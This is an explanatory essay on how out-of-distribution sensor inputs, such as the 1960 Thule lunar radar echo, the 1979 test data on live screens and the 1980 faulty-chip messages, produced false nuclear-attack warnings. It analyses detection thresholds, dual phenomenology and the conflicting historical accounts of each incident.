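# Catching out-of-distribution sensor inputs before they trigger consequential automated actions

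## What is an out-of-distribution sensor input, and how does a warning system handle one?

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source or situation that the data and assumptions behind a system do not cover. The term comes from machine learning, where a program's "distribution" is, roughly, the spread of examples it learned from, but systems that do not learn can have the same problem. For example, a smoke alarm that responds to particles in the air may also respond to steam from a shower. Most households tolerate that, but a false alarm is harder to tolerate when it can trigger an action that nobody can undo.

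Nuclear missile-warning networks are the highest-stakes case, and enough of their records are now public to trace what happened during false alarms. Radar echoes from the moon (1960), simulated attack data on live screens (1979), sunlight on clouds (1983) and a research rocket (1995) each reached officers as an apparent sign of a nuclear attack.

### From the sensor to the conference call

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes the American network as it stood when the two senators investigated false alerts from June 1980 for the Senate Armed Services Committee. The network's sensors were satellites, which detected the heat of burning missile motors, and ground radars. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS) scanned for intercontinental missiles, and the Pave Paws radars scanned the sea for missiles launched from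 submarines. Computers and communication lines linked these sensors to four command posts: NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that judged whether North America was under attack; the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; and the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, describes the steps that followed when a satellite detected a bright infrared source. The satellite relayed the signal to a ground station, where a computer analyzed it and passed the result to an operator. The computer then generated a message to the command posts, whose staff checked that the site had really sent it, while the sensors kept tracking the object. Specialists at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, called the sensor site, compared the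 object with the more than 4,000 already in space, checked solar activity and asked for any relevant intelligence.

An unfamiliar source enters this chain at the analysis step. According to Hart and Goldwater, the satellites observed infrared signatures (the pattern of heat a source gives off) and compared them with signatures previously observed from Soviet missiles. The senators noted that other phenomena, in the atmosphere and on the ground, give similar infrared indications, so resemblance to a missile signature does not establish that the source is a missile. A file of past missile signatures has no entry for a cause that nobody has thought of, and if such a source gives off heat in a similar pattern, the nearest match on file is a missile.

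Engineers can allow for a source of noise only after someone has encountered it. Known sources include aurora, solar glare and interference, which a 2011 US Strategic Command instruction lists as noise that sensors must distinguish from a launch (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*).

When anything threatening or ambiguous appeared on the displays, the command posts began a series of conferences. A missile display conference joined the duty officers of the four posts, and ended when NORAD's commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If a threat remained possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started preliminary steps to protect the forces. The last stage, a missile attack conference, would have included the President. Nobody had convened one by October 1980, and Barrett,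 Baum and Hostetler still knew of none when they wrote an appendix to *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013).

Early in this sequence, SAC could send bomber crews to start their aircraft's engines at the first indication of a threat, because a bomber on the ground has only minutes to escape. Hart and Goldwater defended this as prudent. Launching an attack required many more steps, all under senior civilian and military control.

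### Strange data, familiar data and corrupted data

Inputs can fall outside a designer's expectations in different ways, and some are much easier to catch than others.

The most obvious case is data unlike anything seen before, such as a heat source that stays in one place and burns for an hour, when every missile on file climbs and burns out within minutes. An anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is and flags those beyond a threshold, should catch it easily.

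Data that look familiar but have an unexpected cause are harder to catch. On 3 October 1979, a radar at Mt. Hebo, Oregon, used to detect submarine-launched missiles, picked up a rocket body in a low orbit close to decay. The radar generated a report of a launch and an impact. A falling rocket body is a large metal object on a path that meets the ground, and a program that extends that path in both directions will presumably find a launch point as well as an impact point.

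The officers on duty escalated the report as far as a threat assessment conference. At four in the morning, the Pentagon's command center telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, to report that a submarine had launched a missile off the Oregon coast. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), a publication of declassified records, Odom found the call "chilling" and wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

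An in-distribution input resembles the data the designers used to build the system, whether or not its cause is the expected one. The rocket body was the wrong kind of source for a launch report, but its radar track looked enough like a submarine missile's to pass as in-distribution. NORAD tracked thousands of orbiting objects and so had arguably planned for rocket bodies, yet the launch report was still issued. A check that measures only how unusual the data look has little basis for flagging such an input.

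Data can also go wrong after it leaves the sensor. In June 1980, a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment put 2s at random into messages that should have shown zero missiles, although no sensor had detected anything. This was a fault and not a novel scene, and an engineer would deal with it by checking messages for errors, since better recognition of missiles would not help. It is still relevant here because the person or program that acts on a message or display assumes it reflects what a sensor measured. When that assumption fails, the input is outside what the designers planned for, and it can trigger the same action as a misread cloud.

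### False alarms, missed detections and the threshold

A false alarm is a warning when the event has not happened. A missed detection is no warning, or a warning that somebody dismisses, when the event has happened. In the simplest model a detector gives each input a score *x* for how much it looks like a missile, and raises a warning when *x* is above a threshold *t*. The two error rates are then:

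- false alarms: P(*x* > *t*, given no missile)
- missed detections: P(*x* ≤ *t*, given a missile)

Raising *t* reduces false alarms but increases missed detections. No setting of *t* eliminates both as long as some harmless sources score as high as some real missiles.

Hart and Goldwater described the same trade-off. The system had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overwhelming its operators with irrelevant detections, and they called this balance "a continuing problem". The Strategic Command instruction says that the relationship between doing the job and making anomalous reports can be adjusted, but that the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. Hayes points out that commanders facing short-range missiles in a regional war accept more false reports in exchange for speed. The instruction,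 by contrast, leaves little room for error in warnings of an attack on North America.

Marsh applied the idea to the decision to launch, where the two possible errors are holding back when an attack is coming and firing when none is. She argued that nobody can make one error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true when the evidence is fixed, but more evidence can reduce both errors, which is the reason to have a second kind of sensor.

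### Dual phenomenology and the time it takes

Dual phenomenology means requiring confirmation from two sensors that rely on different physical effects. In the American network, satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor, and radar then had to find a solid object in flight. Reflected sunlight may look like a hot plume to an infrared sensor, but there is no object for radar to track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* (1985), no significant action was taken until another source verified the satellites' sighting, except when there was early and substantial evidence from a single source.

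Marsh tried to work out how much this helps. She took six threat assessment conferences in six years as a rate of one false alarm a year. If a president were willing to launch on one unconfirmed alarm, the expected wait for an accidental war could be as short as a year. With two sensors, two false alarms have to overlap, and for at least the three minutes that she allowed for carrying out a launch order. For an intercontinental missile with a flight time of 30 minutes, the second alarm must therefore begin within 27 minutes of the first. Treating alarms as independent and random in time, with a rate λ of one a year, she got

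P(*X* ≤ 27 minutes) = 1 − e^(−27λ) ≈ 27 / (365 × 24 × 60) ≈ 0.00005

where *X* is the time between alarms and λ is converted to a rate per minute. That comes to about one overlap in 19,467 years. Marsh considered even this pessimistic, since she had counted any two alarms, including two from the same kind of sensor.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks are independent. A common-cause failure violates that assumption because one fault or condition makes several supposedly separate checks wrong at once. RAND, a research organization, gives the example of a conventional weapon on a converted intercontinental missile, which satellites and radars could both register as a genuine attack even while working correctly.

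The rule could also become easier to satisfy in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, who wrote that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them could justify a high-confidence assessment. By that account, a false alarm from one sensor and a period of political tension would together have counted as confirmation. I would not call that dual phenomenology, because political tension is not a measurement of anything in the sky.

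Confirmation also takes time. Marsh estimated that an intercontinental missile flies for 25 to 30 minutes and a submarine-launched missile for roughly 9 to 12, and that the second detection comes 5.5 to 9.5 minutes after launch. By her estimates, a president who waited for it would have 13.5 to 20.5 minutes to decide in the intercontinental case, and at most 2.5 minutes, possibly none, in the submarine case.

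These numbers underlie the long argument over launch on warning, the policy of firing missiles after sensors detect an attack and before the first warhead lands. The BMEWS radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Satellites that detect the launch itself extend the warning closer to the full flight time of about 30 minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined "launch under attack" the same way as launch on warning, but in Marsh's usage only launch under attack requires dual phenomenology.

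Supporters such as Harold Brown, later secretary of defense, thought the option would deter an attack on American missile silos, because the silos might be empty when the warheads arrived. Paul Nitze, a veteran official, thought it "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis. The National Security Council's planners had already pointed out in an early study that a false alarm is much worse in the missile age because commanders can recall a bomber but not a missile.

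### How often the system reported something

Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. The routine conferences all followed either a sensor's detection of some real physical phenomenon or a change in the sensors' own set-up. Marsh obtained a longer series from NORAD:

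| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

The rise is weak evidence that the system was getting worse. Marsh attributed the rise to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for convening a conference.

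Her table also helps explain a larger figure, the 20,784 false indications of missile attack between 1977 and 1984 that *Let's go No-LOW* cites from the Center for Defense Information. The article says more than 5 percent of them were serious enough for a second look. The routine conferences in the table total 17,796, which leaves 2,988 for 1984, similar to the years before it. The 999 conferences on possible threats equal 5.6 percent of the routine ones, which fits the article's "more than 5 percent". The 20,784 is therefore very probably a count of routine conferences, and because NORAD also held these for changes to its own sensors, it should not be used as a count of false attack warnings.

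Threat assessment conferences were far rarer. Hart and Goldwater listed four for 1979 and the first half of 1980, caused by the Mt. Hebo rocket body, the simulated data of November 1979, a real Soviet exercise on 15 March 1980 and the faulty chip of 3 June 1980. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told his superior that the Soviet exercise had sent up four submarine missiles from the Kuril Islands, and that the "threat fan" of one, the range of places where it might come down, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, added a fifth conference, on 6 June 1980, in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). Four is the better count, because a White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officers contained the incident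 below the level of a threat assessment conference, and NORAD's own figures agree.

GAO's auditors judged the failures of November 1979 and June 1980, where the data went wrong inside the computers, to be preventable. But they said false launch reports from a radar could happen again, "because no system can be built to cover all exceptions". Four years later, the head of GAO, Bowsher (1985), told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that false events had not stopped. He also said that NORAD's computers and those of the other command posts still processed data differently, so the same input could lead to different assessments.

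## Why did a radar in Greenland report the moon as a missile attack in 1960?

One of the earliest well-documented out-of-distribution sensor inputs came on 5 October 1960, days after the BMEWS station at Thule, Greenland, began monitoring for missiles. The moon rose in front of the radars, and the alarm at NORAD went to its highest level. The radars were working as designed, but their method of measuring distance made the moon appear close. The Air Force had postponed the equipment that might have revealed the error.

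### Two fans and no tracker

Thule had four search radars, each with a fixed reflector 400 feet wide and 165 feet high. Together they covered 160 degrees of the horizon, over northern Europe and north-central Asia. Each radar projected two thin fans of radio energy, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon, and swept its beams from side to side within a few seconds. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Force's Air Defense Command, gives an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles (about 4,600 km).

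A missile climbing out of the Soviet Union would cross the lower fan and then the upper one. According to Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (1960), published two months before the incident, echoes from the lower fan gave the missile's position and velocity, and "seconds later" the upper fan gave a second set of measurements. By then the motor had burned out and the missile was coasting, so the computer could extend its path back to the launch point and forward to the place and time of impact.

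The Air Force originally wanted three fans from each radar and three tracking radars at Thule. A tracking radar is a steerable dish that can lock on to one object and follow it. Ray lists reducing the rate of false alarms among its purposes. To stay under an $822.7 million spending ceiling, the Air Force dropped the third fan and postponed the trackers. It approved one tracker for Thule in August 1960, and contractors worked on it from that October until July 1961.

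So on 5 October nobody at Thule could point a second instrument at a suspicious object, and no other station could check it. Clear, Alaska, reached its first operational capability on 30 June 1961, according to NORAD's history of that half-year, and Fylingdales, England, followed in 1963. The first operational warning satellite was more than ten years away.

### How the moon came to look close

The radars could detect the moon well beyond their estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles because that range applies to missile-sized objects, and larger objects can be detected from further away. The moon is about 83 times as far away as that range. Since the power of an echo falls with the fourth power of distance, the moon's echo is nearly 50 million times weaker than it would be at 2,500 nautical miles. But the moon's disc has an area of about 9.5 trillion square meters, compared with perhaps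 one square meter for a warhead. Even if lunar rock reflects only a few percent of the energy, the moon's echo is still thousands of times stronger than that of a warhead at the edge of the radars' range.

The more serious problem was the distance the radar assigned to that echo. A pulse radar measures distance by timing. If an echo comes back *t* seconds after a pulse, the object is at a distance of *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light and the division by two allows for the trip out and back. This works only if the echo belongs to the most recent pulse. An echo from a very distant object arrives after later pulses have gone out, and the radar, timing it from the latest of those, reads the object as much nearer than it is. Engineers call this range ambiguity. For a radar that sends *f* pulses a second, the longest distance it can measure without ambiguity is

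R = c / (2f)

ArmsNet, an online weapons catalog, lists a rate of 27 pulses a second for this type of radar. It is a weak source, and the entry may not describe the equipment of 1960 because the Air Force modernized the radars in 1971. But at 27 pulses a second the formula gives 5,550 km, or 3,000 nautical miles, the maximum range that Electronics World printed in 1960.

The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds to return, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, an early-1960s profile of Brainerd Holmes, the engineer who had run the BMEWS project. In 2.6 seconds a radar at this rate sends about 70 more pulses:

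27 × 2.6 = 70.2 pulse intervals

The radar cannot count the 70 complete intervals. It measures only the remaining 0.2 of an interval, so the moon appears to be 0.2 × 5,550 km, or about 1,100 km, from Greenland. This result is extremely sensitive to rounding. Time also gives the moon's distance as 240,000 miles, which is 69.6 intervals and produces an apparent distance of about 3,200 km. The moon could have appeared anywhere within the radar's range, depending on how far away it was that day.

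Army engineers had already bounced radar off the moon in 1946, in Project Diana. According to ETHW, an engineering-history site, the project's only official basis was a Pentagon directive to look into ways of detecting ballistic missiles. Yet the Air Force's 1957 requirement for BMEWS, which specified that the system reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, did not mention the moon. In March 1960 Tom Driberg, a British member of Parliament, asked whether the planned station at Fylingdales would be able to tell missiles from meteor trails, satellites or flocks of birds, but he did not mention the moon either. According to Hansard (1960), the record of Parliament's debates, the minister answered that identification was "very certain".

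The moon was therefore an out-of-distribution input for the warning system. Many people knew that radar could reach the moon, but the system's design did not account for this.

Oddly, the tests did not reveal the problem. Electronics World reported in August that the radars were already transmitting as part of an "exhaustive test program", and the moon must have passed through the fans during those weeks. Perhaps the contractors had not yet connected the radars to the computer that raised the alarm.

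### What the official histories record

According to Ray, an object appeared in the radar's lower fan as the moon rose, and in the upper fan 20 minutes later. The alarm at NORAD reached level five, the highest at the time. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no impact predictions followed.

*The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a 1975 study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, also reports that the impact points were missing and adds that SAC also treated the alarm as false. It mentions echoes in only one of the fans, while Ray reports them in both.

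NORAD's display could show a top-level alarm with no predicted impact. Ray lists the alarm level and the calculated impact areas as separate items on the display. The computer also had little data from which to calculate an impact. It needed two sightings, seconds apart, that a single coasting missile could have produced, but the radar's two sightings of the moon were 20 minutes apart. Planners expected a missile's whole flight to last between 33 and 46 minutes.

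Waiting for the moon to reach the upper fan would have been dangerous, because that took more than 15 minutes and a missile detected with only the system's minimum 15 minutes left would have landed by then. Neither history gives the time when the staff reached their decision.

The 20 minutes are also hard to reconcile with the angles of the fans. The moon can climb at most about 15 degrees an hour times the cosine of the latitude. Thule lies 927 miles from the North Pole, at a latitude of roughly 76.6 degrees, so the limit there is about 3.5 degrees an hour. Climbing from 3.5 to 7 degrees should have taken at least an hour. In 20 minutes the moon could have risen little more than one degree.

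The thickness of the beams explains some of the difference. ArmsNet gives a beam height of one degree, which leaves 2.5 degrees between the top of the lower beam and the bottom of the upper one. The moon would take about 43 minutes to cross that gap. An echo as strong as the moon's might also register at the faint edges of a beam, which would shorten the time further. The 20-minute figure may also be wrong. In a 1973 retelling reprinted in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Alice in Wonderland*, 20 minutes is how long the staff took to identify the moon, so different accounts use the same figure for different parts of the story. Whether the moon took 20 minutes or an hour, a missile would pass between the beams faster.

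### The other accounts

Gene McManus, a technician who worked on Thule's tracking radar, writes in *BMEWS* (1996) that the angles, speeds and Doppler readings did not match the computer's model of a real threat. (Doppler is the shift in an echo's frequency that shows how fast an object is approaching or receding.) But there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer, which sent thousands of warnings to NORAD.

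The mismatch in speed is plausible, because the Earth's rotation carries Thule towards a rising moon at about 100 meters a second, while an intercontinental missile travels at several kilometers a second. The large number of returns is plausible too. The moon climbs so slowly that it would stay inside a beam one degree high for a quarter of an hour or more, and every sweep could add another detection, which might be how one object was reported as many missiles. Accounts differ on the number. *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* (Gulf News) reports "dozens", while *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII* (Today I Found Out) reports nearly 1,000.

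If McManus is right, the computer already had the measurements that ruled out a missile, and the alarm went to the top level anyway. An automatic test of whether a track is physically possible could have used those measurements. However, his account is the only one with this detail, and he published it 36 years later. He also writes that NORAD's staff locked the doors of Cheyenne Mountain for several hours, but in 1960 NORAD's command center was still a three-story building at Ent Air Force Base in Colorado Springs, and the Air Force did not expect the underground one before 1963. McManus probably knew the radars at first hand but had only heard about the events in Colorado from others.

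According to Time's profile, Holmes was roused from bed in New Jersey, listened to a description of the signals over the telephone, and realized that the pulses had hit the moon. This account is compatible with the official histories, because the officers could reject the alarm before anybody knew the cause. Wainstein and colleagues say that a later investigation identified the moon as the cause. Time also describes a "frantic flap", with bombers poised on the runways, which is harder to reconcile with a study in which NORAD and SAC both treated the alarm as false.

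According to Hansard for 29 November 1960, the Prime Minister assured members that no British forces had gone on alert, and no American forces in Britain. He said nothing about bases in the United States. Hansard for 15 December 1960 records a member referring in passing to the alarm at Thule "when the moon set off the electronic equipment", so the cause was public within ten weeks.

Time's *Actuals*, a review from Kennedy's presidency, describes another early account, a dramatized television re-creation in which more than a hundred objects appear on NORAD's screens. The computers show no point of origin and no impact points, and NORAD's commander decides that it is not an attack. The producers may have invented some of what the screens show, since engineers did not finish the data links from Thule until December 1960. But the program matches Ray's account of the decisive clue, and it aired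 within about three years of the event.

In the version now told most often, the alert was called off because of where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was at the time. According to Today I Found Out, NORAD's deputy commander, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was and learned that he was at the United Nations in New York. Slemon then called off the alert, reasoning that the Soviets would not attack a city with their own leader in it. Ray, Wainstein and colleagues, and Time's review do not mention Khrushchev. Slemon may still have asked, since a question over the telephone might not be recorded in the history of a radar program. But the same article says that the stations at Clear and Fylingdales failed to confirm the attack, when neither was yet operating, and it places NORAD underground before it had moved there. The article is therefore weak evidence that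 Khrushchev's whereabouts decided anything, whatever weight such political context deserves in general.

The claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9 percent certainty appears in Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, but in neither official history. Wright adds that some accounts describe calm at NORAD and others "a sense of panic". The older documents support the accounts of calm, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) agrees with them, describing the report as "quickly understood to be false". Official histories have a reason to make officers look composed, but they are not the only evidence that there were no impact points.

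### The moon filter and the surprises after it

According to Wright, engineers had a repair within weeks. Ray says only that the repair kept moon echoes from reaching the computer. McManus describes it as a device that technicians called the "Moon Gater". When astronomers' tables showed that the moon was due to rise in one of the radar's sectors, the staff switched on the device, which changed the receiver's frequency every second and a half.

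The fix relied on the same delay that had caused the problem. A missile's echo returns in less than four hundredths of a second, almost always before the next frequency change. The moon's echo takes 2.6 seconds, so the receiver was tuned to another frequency by the time it arrived. The transmitter presumably changed frequency at the same time, or the receiver would have missed the missiles' echoes too. This was better than programming the computer to ignore everything from the moon's direction, which would have left a moving gap in coverage where a real missile could pass unreported.

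It had a smaller drawback in that the receivers now ran slightly off their proper tuning. This routinely turned lights in the monitoring rooms yellow, the warning for a component in marginal condition, so technicians had to get used to a warning light that usually meant nothing.

More false alarms followed, some from vehicles driving near the reflectors and others from signal generators that technicians used to service the receivers. The electrical noise from both looked like threats, but only ever in one fan, and according to Ray, NORAD's staff did not overreact. The Air Force fitted suppression kits to the vehicles and confined the generators to shielded rooms.

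Satellites and their fragments were a harder case, because they set off both fans, at Clear as well as at Thule. A satellite, like a warhead, is a solid object coasting through space at great speed, and two brief sightings may not show clearly whether its path meets the ground. Driberg had named satellites in his question to the minister, but engineers did not install a modification against them until July 1961, more than a year later.

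By April 1961, the Pentagon's research and engineering office (ODDR&E) was describing lunar echoes, remarkable a few years earlier, as a "nuisance" that radars had to screen out (*Assessment of Ballistic Missile Defense Program*, 1961). At the start of 1962, Ray described the false alarm problem as one that BMEWS had "encountered and resolved".

Patching worked on the sources it targeted. The moon, passing trucks and satellites all come back often, so a new system encounters them early, and one repair prevents many later alarms. Whatever remains unpatched is therefore likely to be rare. Wright argues the same about present-day systems, where some surprises may be so infrequent that they have not happened yet, and could confuse a warning center for longer than the moon did.

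A patch also applies only to the equipment it was made for. Thule and Clear had received their satellite fix 18 years before the Mt. Hebo radar mistook a rocket body for a missile, this time with a predicted impact.

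## How did simulated and corrupted data reach live warning screens in 1979 and 1980?

On 9 November 1979, and three more times in May and June 1980, officers saw missiles on their screens although no sensor had detected anything. In the earlier incidents involving the moon and the Mt. Hebo rocket body, radars had detected real objects and computers had misread them. This time the errors began inside NORAD's computers. In November 1979 the computers displayed a simulated attack as a real one, and in 1980 a faulty chip changed digits in routine messages. The simulated attack was much harder to recognize as false from the screen alone than the corrupted messages were.

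### Test data on the live display

NORAD's 427M warning computer system was still under development in 1979, and programmers tested new software on the machines that handled live warnings. On 9 November, a test scenario simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the missile warning display. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, passed on the explanation Harold Brown, by then secretary of defense, had written for President Carter.

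Brown wrote that NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the display was false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid. The computers automatically sent the same warning to command centers in the United States, Canada and Britain, and a senior officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. More than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared to be on their way. The headlines to a later National Security Archive collection of records give a total of 1,400 missiles, presumably including those launched from land.

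NORAD alerted its interceptor force, and ten fighters took off. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, the National Emergency Airborne Command Post also took off. This was a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct forces in a nuclear war. Neither the president nor the secretary of defense was on board.

*November 9, 1979*, an entry by Air Force historians, reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to declare that no attack was under way. Brown told Carter that the conference had reached that conclusion in less than six minutes. Both figures may be right if the historians counted up to NORAD's formal assessment and Brown did not.

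Accounts also differ on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews to a higher alert, and Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, describes a "full alert". Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. He had a reason to be reassuring, but he was writing in secret to the president within two weeks of the event. Bomber crews did start their engines in June 1980, so the later accounts may have merged the two incidents.

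### The wrong tape

According to the National Security Archive, software that was simulating an attack to test the 427M computers "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". The Archive calls the more familiar story, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. Reporters got that story from Pentagon briefings at the time, and Wright repeats it. There may still have been a tape, since a State Department cable to the NATO allies blamed the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, but not an operator's error.

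NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger, had a review board look into the failure for four months, much as the Air Force investigates a plane crash. Hartinger (1980) reported that the board could not reproduce what had gone wrong in a device called the Message Generator Recorder, even in a final test on 14 February. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

Better labels and training might be enough to stop a technician from picking up the wrong tape, but if nobody knows how test data entered the live system, the only dependable repair is to remove the connection between testing and the live system. NORAD's staff had seen the danger and asked for a separate test computer, but the request had failed for lack of funds.

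Brown's immediate remedy was weaker. It barred anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without coordinating the connection and warning everyone concerned. He told Carter that this had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence.

Simulated or test data was again reported as real twice in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) contains two memoranda on these incidents. On 5 March, engineers were running simulations at a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, not yet in operation, when its computer classed one simulated target as real and reported it to NORAD. On 6 March, during a test of a satellite ground station in Australia, an operator set a switch to the wrong position and the station sent out test data as real data. The mistake was made in Australia according to one memorandum, but the other attributes it to an operator at Buckley, in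 Colorado, who had passed on the wrong instruction.

Nobody outside the warning network reacted to either mistake, because this time people knew about the tests. For the satellite test, the organizers had briefed every command post 72 hours ahead, switched on warning lights at NORAD and kept a telephone conference open throughout, with a general supervising. Brown's rule therefore helped people recognize test data but did not keep it out. Hartinger's letter, with its assurance of "stringent safeguards" against a repetition, is dated 14 March, eight days after the second mistake.

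### Why the content gave nothing away

People who write test scenarios make the data as realistic as they can, so that it exercises the system as a real attack would. According to Wright, there was "no mistaking" the pattern of an attack on command centers, bombers and missile silos. In the opening section's terms, the simulated attack was an in-distribution input with an unexpected cause.

Suppose the only two explanations for a screen full of missiles are an attack and stray test data. The odds between them are then

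P(attack | screen) / P(test | screen) = [P(attack) / P(test)] × [P(screen | attack) / P(screen | test)]

The last factor is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. An attack and a perfect simulation of one would put the same picture on the screen, so the ratio is 1 and studying the picture would not change an officer's odds of an attack versus a test.

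An anomaly detector has the same difficulty. If it were built on an ordinary morning's data, it would flag 1,400 missiles, but it would also flag a real attack. A detector built on recordings of exercises would pass both as normal. The 5 March incident shows the problem on a small scale, since the radar's computer had to tell simulated targets from real ones and misclassified one.

Data from the sensors themselves exposed the error in November. Satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to all four command posts as well as to NORAD's computers. Brown wrote that within sixty seconds, officials at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed discrepancies that a real mass attack could not have produced, and that NORAD's own staff began to notice them at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites reported no launches and the radars had detected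 none of the 200 submarine missiles on the display.

It mattered that the satellites were working as well as reporting no launches, since a broken satellite would also have reported none. The direct lines could also expose the false data only if the data entered the system after those lines had branched off. In November they did, because the scenario was running in the computers at Cheyenne Mountain. On 6 March the test data started at the satellite's ground station, so the direct line from that satellite would presumably have carried them too, leaving only the radars and the advance notice to contradict them.

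All four command posts showed the attack because they were displaying the output of the same computers, which made this a common-cause failure. Wright gives their agreement as a reason why the attack did not look like a local glitch, but four matching screens were no better evidence of an attack than one.

### Zeros and twos

The false warnings of 1980 came from test messages that NORAD sent continuously to check that its lines to the other command posts were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the fields for the number of missiles. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled them, and when one of its chips failed, some of the zeros became 2s, so the messages reported 2, 200 or 2,020 missiles.

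The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives the numbers at each post. NORAD's timeline, which the National Security Archive published as *3/6 June False Indications*, fills in some of the posts that showed nothing:

| Date | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate command center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200, later 220 | none |
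| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 |

Random 2s cannot be the whole explanation, because the table also contains a 6 and a 9. An appendix to Hart and Goldwater's report identifies the chip as a 74175, a common type that stores four bits, enough for one decimal digit. In binary, 0 is 0000 and 2 is 0010, so one wrong bit turns a 0 into a 2. Turning a 0 into a 6 (0110) or a 9 (1001) takes two wrong bits. If the digits did pass through the chip as four-bit values, it was failing in more than one way.

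The engineers were not fully certain what had caused the failure. Four organizations separately examined tarnish on the chip's pins, and all ruled it out as a factor. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD had not been able to make the suspected circuit fail again.

The numbers of 28 May stayed on the screens for about six seconds, and nobody acted on them. On 3 June, at about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes of the first display, SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display then cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board.

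Six minutes after the first display, SAC's screen showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and then 220 intercontinental missiles shown as having already landed.

NORAD's officers saw none of this on their own missile warning screens, because their data bypassed the multiplexer. This made it easier for them to be sure there was no attack, but they also couldn't see what their own equipment was sending to everyone else.

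The Pentagon's duty officer convened a threat assessment conference when, according to Hart and Goldwater, all the command posts already believed the data were wrong. He meant it to end the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. But the conference set off protective measures, including the launch of the Pacific Command's airborne command post. In NORAD's timeline, the launch began two or three minutes before NORAD formally ruled out an attack. The aircraft took seven minutes to get airborne, according to the command's own history, also published by the National Security Archive. So it took off after NORAD had ruled out an attack, and it stayed up for hours.

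At Andrews Air Force Base, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position for takeoff. The Pentagon's senior watch officer held it there because the submarine missiles had disappeared from his screen, according to a fact sheet that national security adviser Brzezinski (1980) circulated.

Soviet sensors might have picked up these movements, which were real even though the missiles were not. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". In June, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might raise their own and start a chain reaction. An official replied only that he hoped the Soviet system was as secure as the American one.

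### The 3 a.m. phone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, who served on the National Security Council staff and later directed the CIA. Odom woke Brzezinski with a telephone call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, and Brzezinski asked him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to report 2,200 missiles. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, since he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that no other warning system had detected a launch.

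Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false warning, which suggests that the call came in November 1979. The Archive's 2012 account dates it to 9 November, and UPI (2019) adds that NORAD's analysts saw the apparent missiles at 3 a.m. that day. Kimball, however, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

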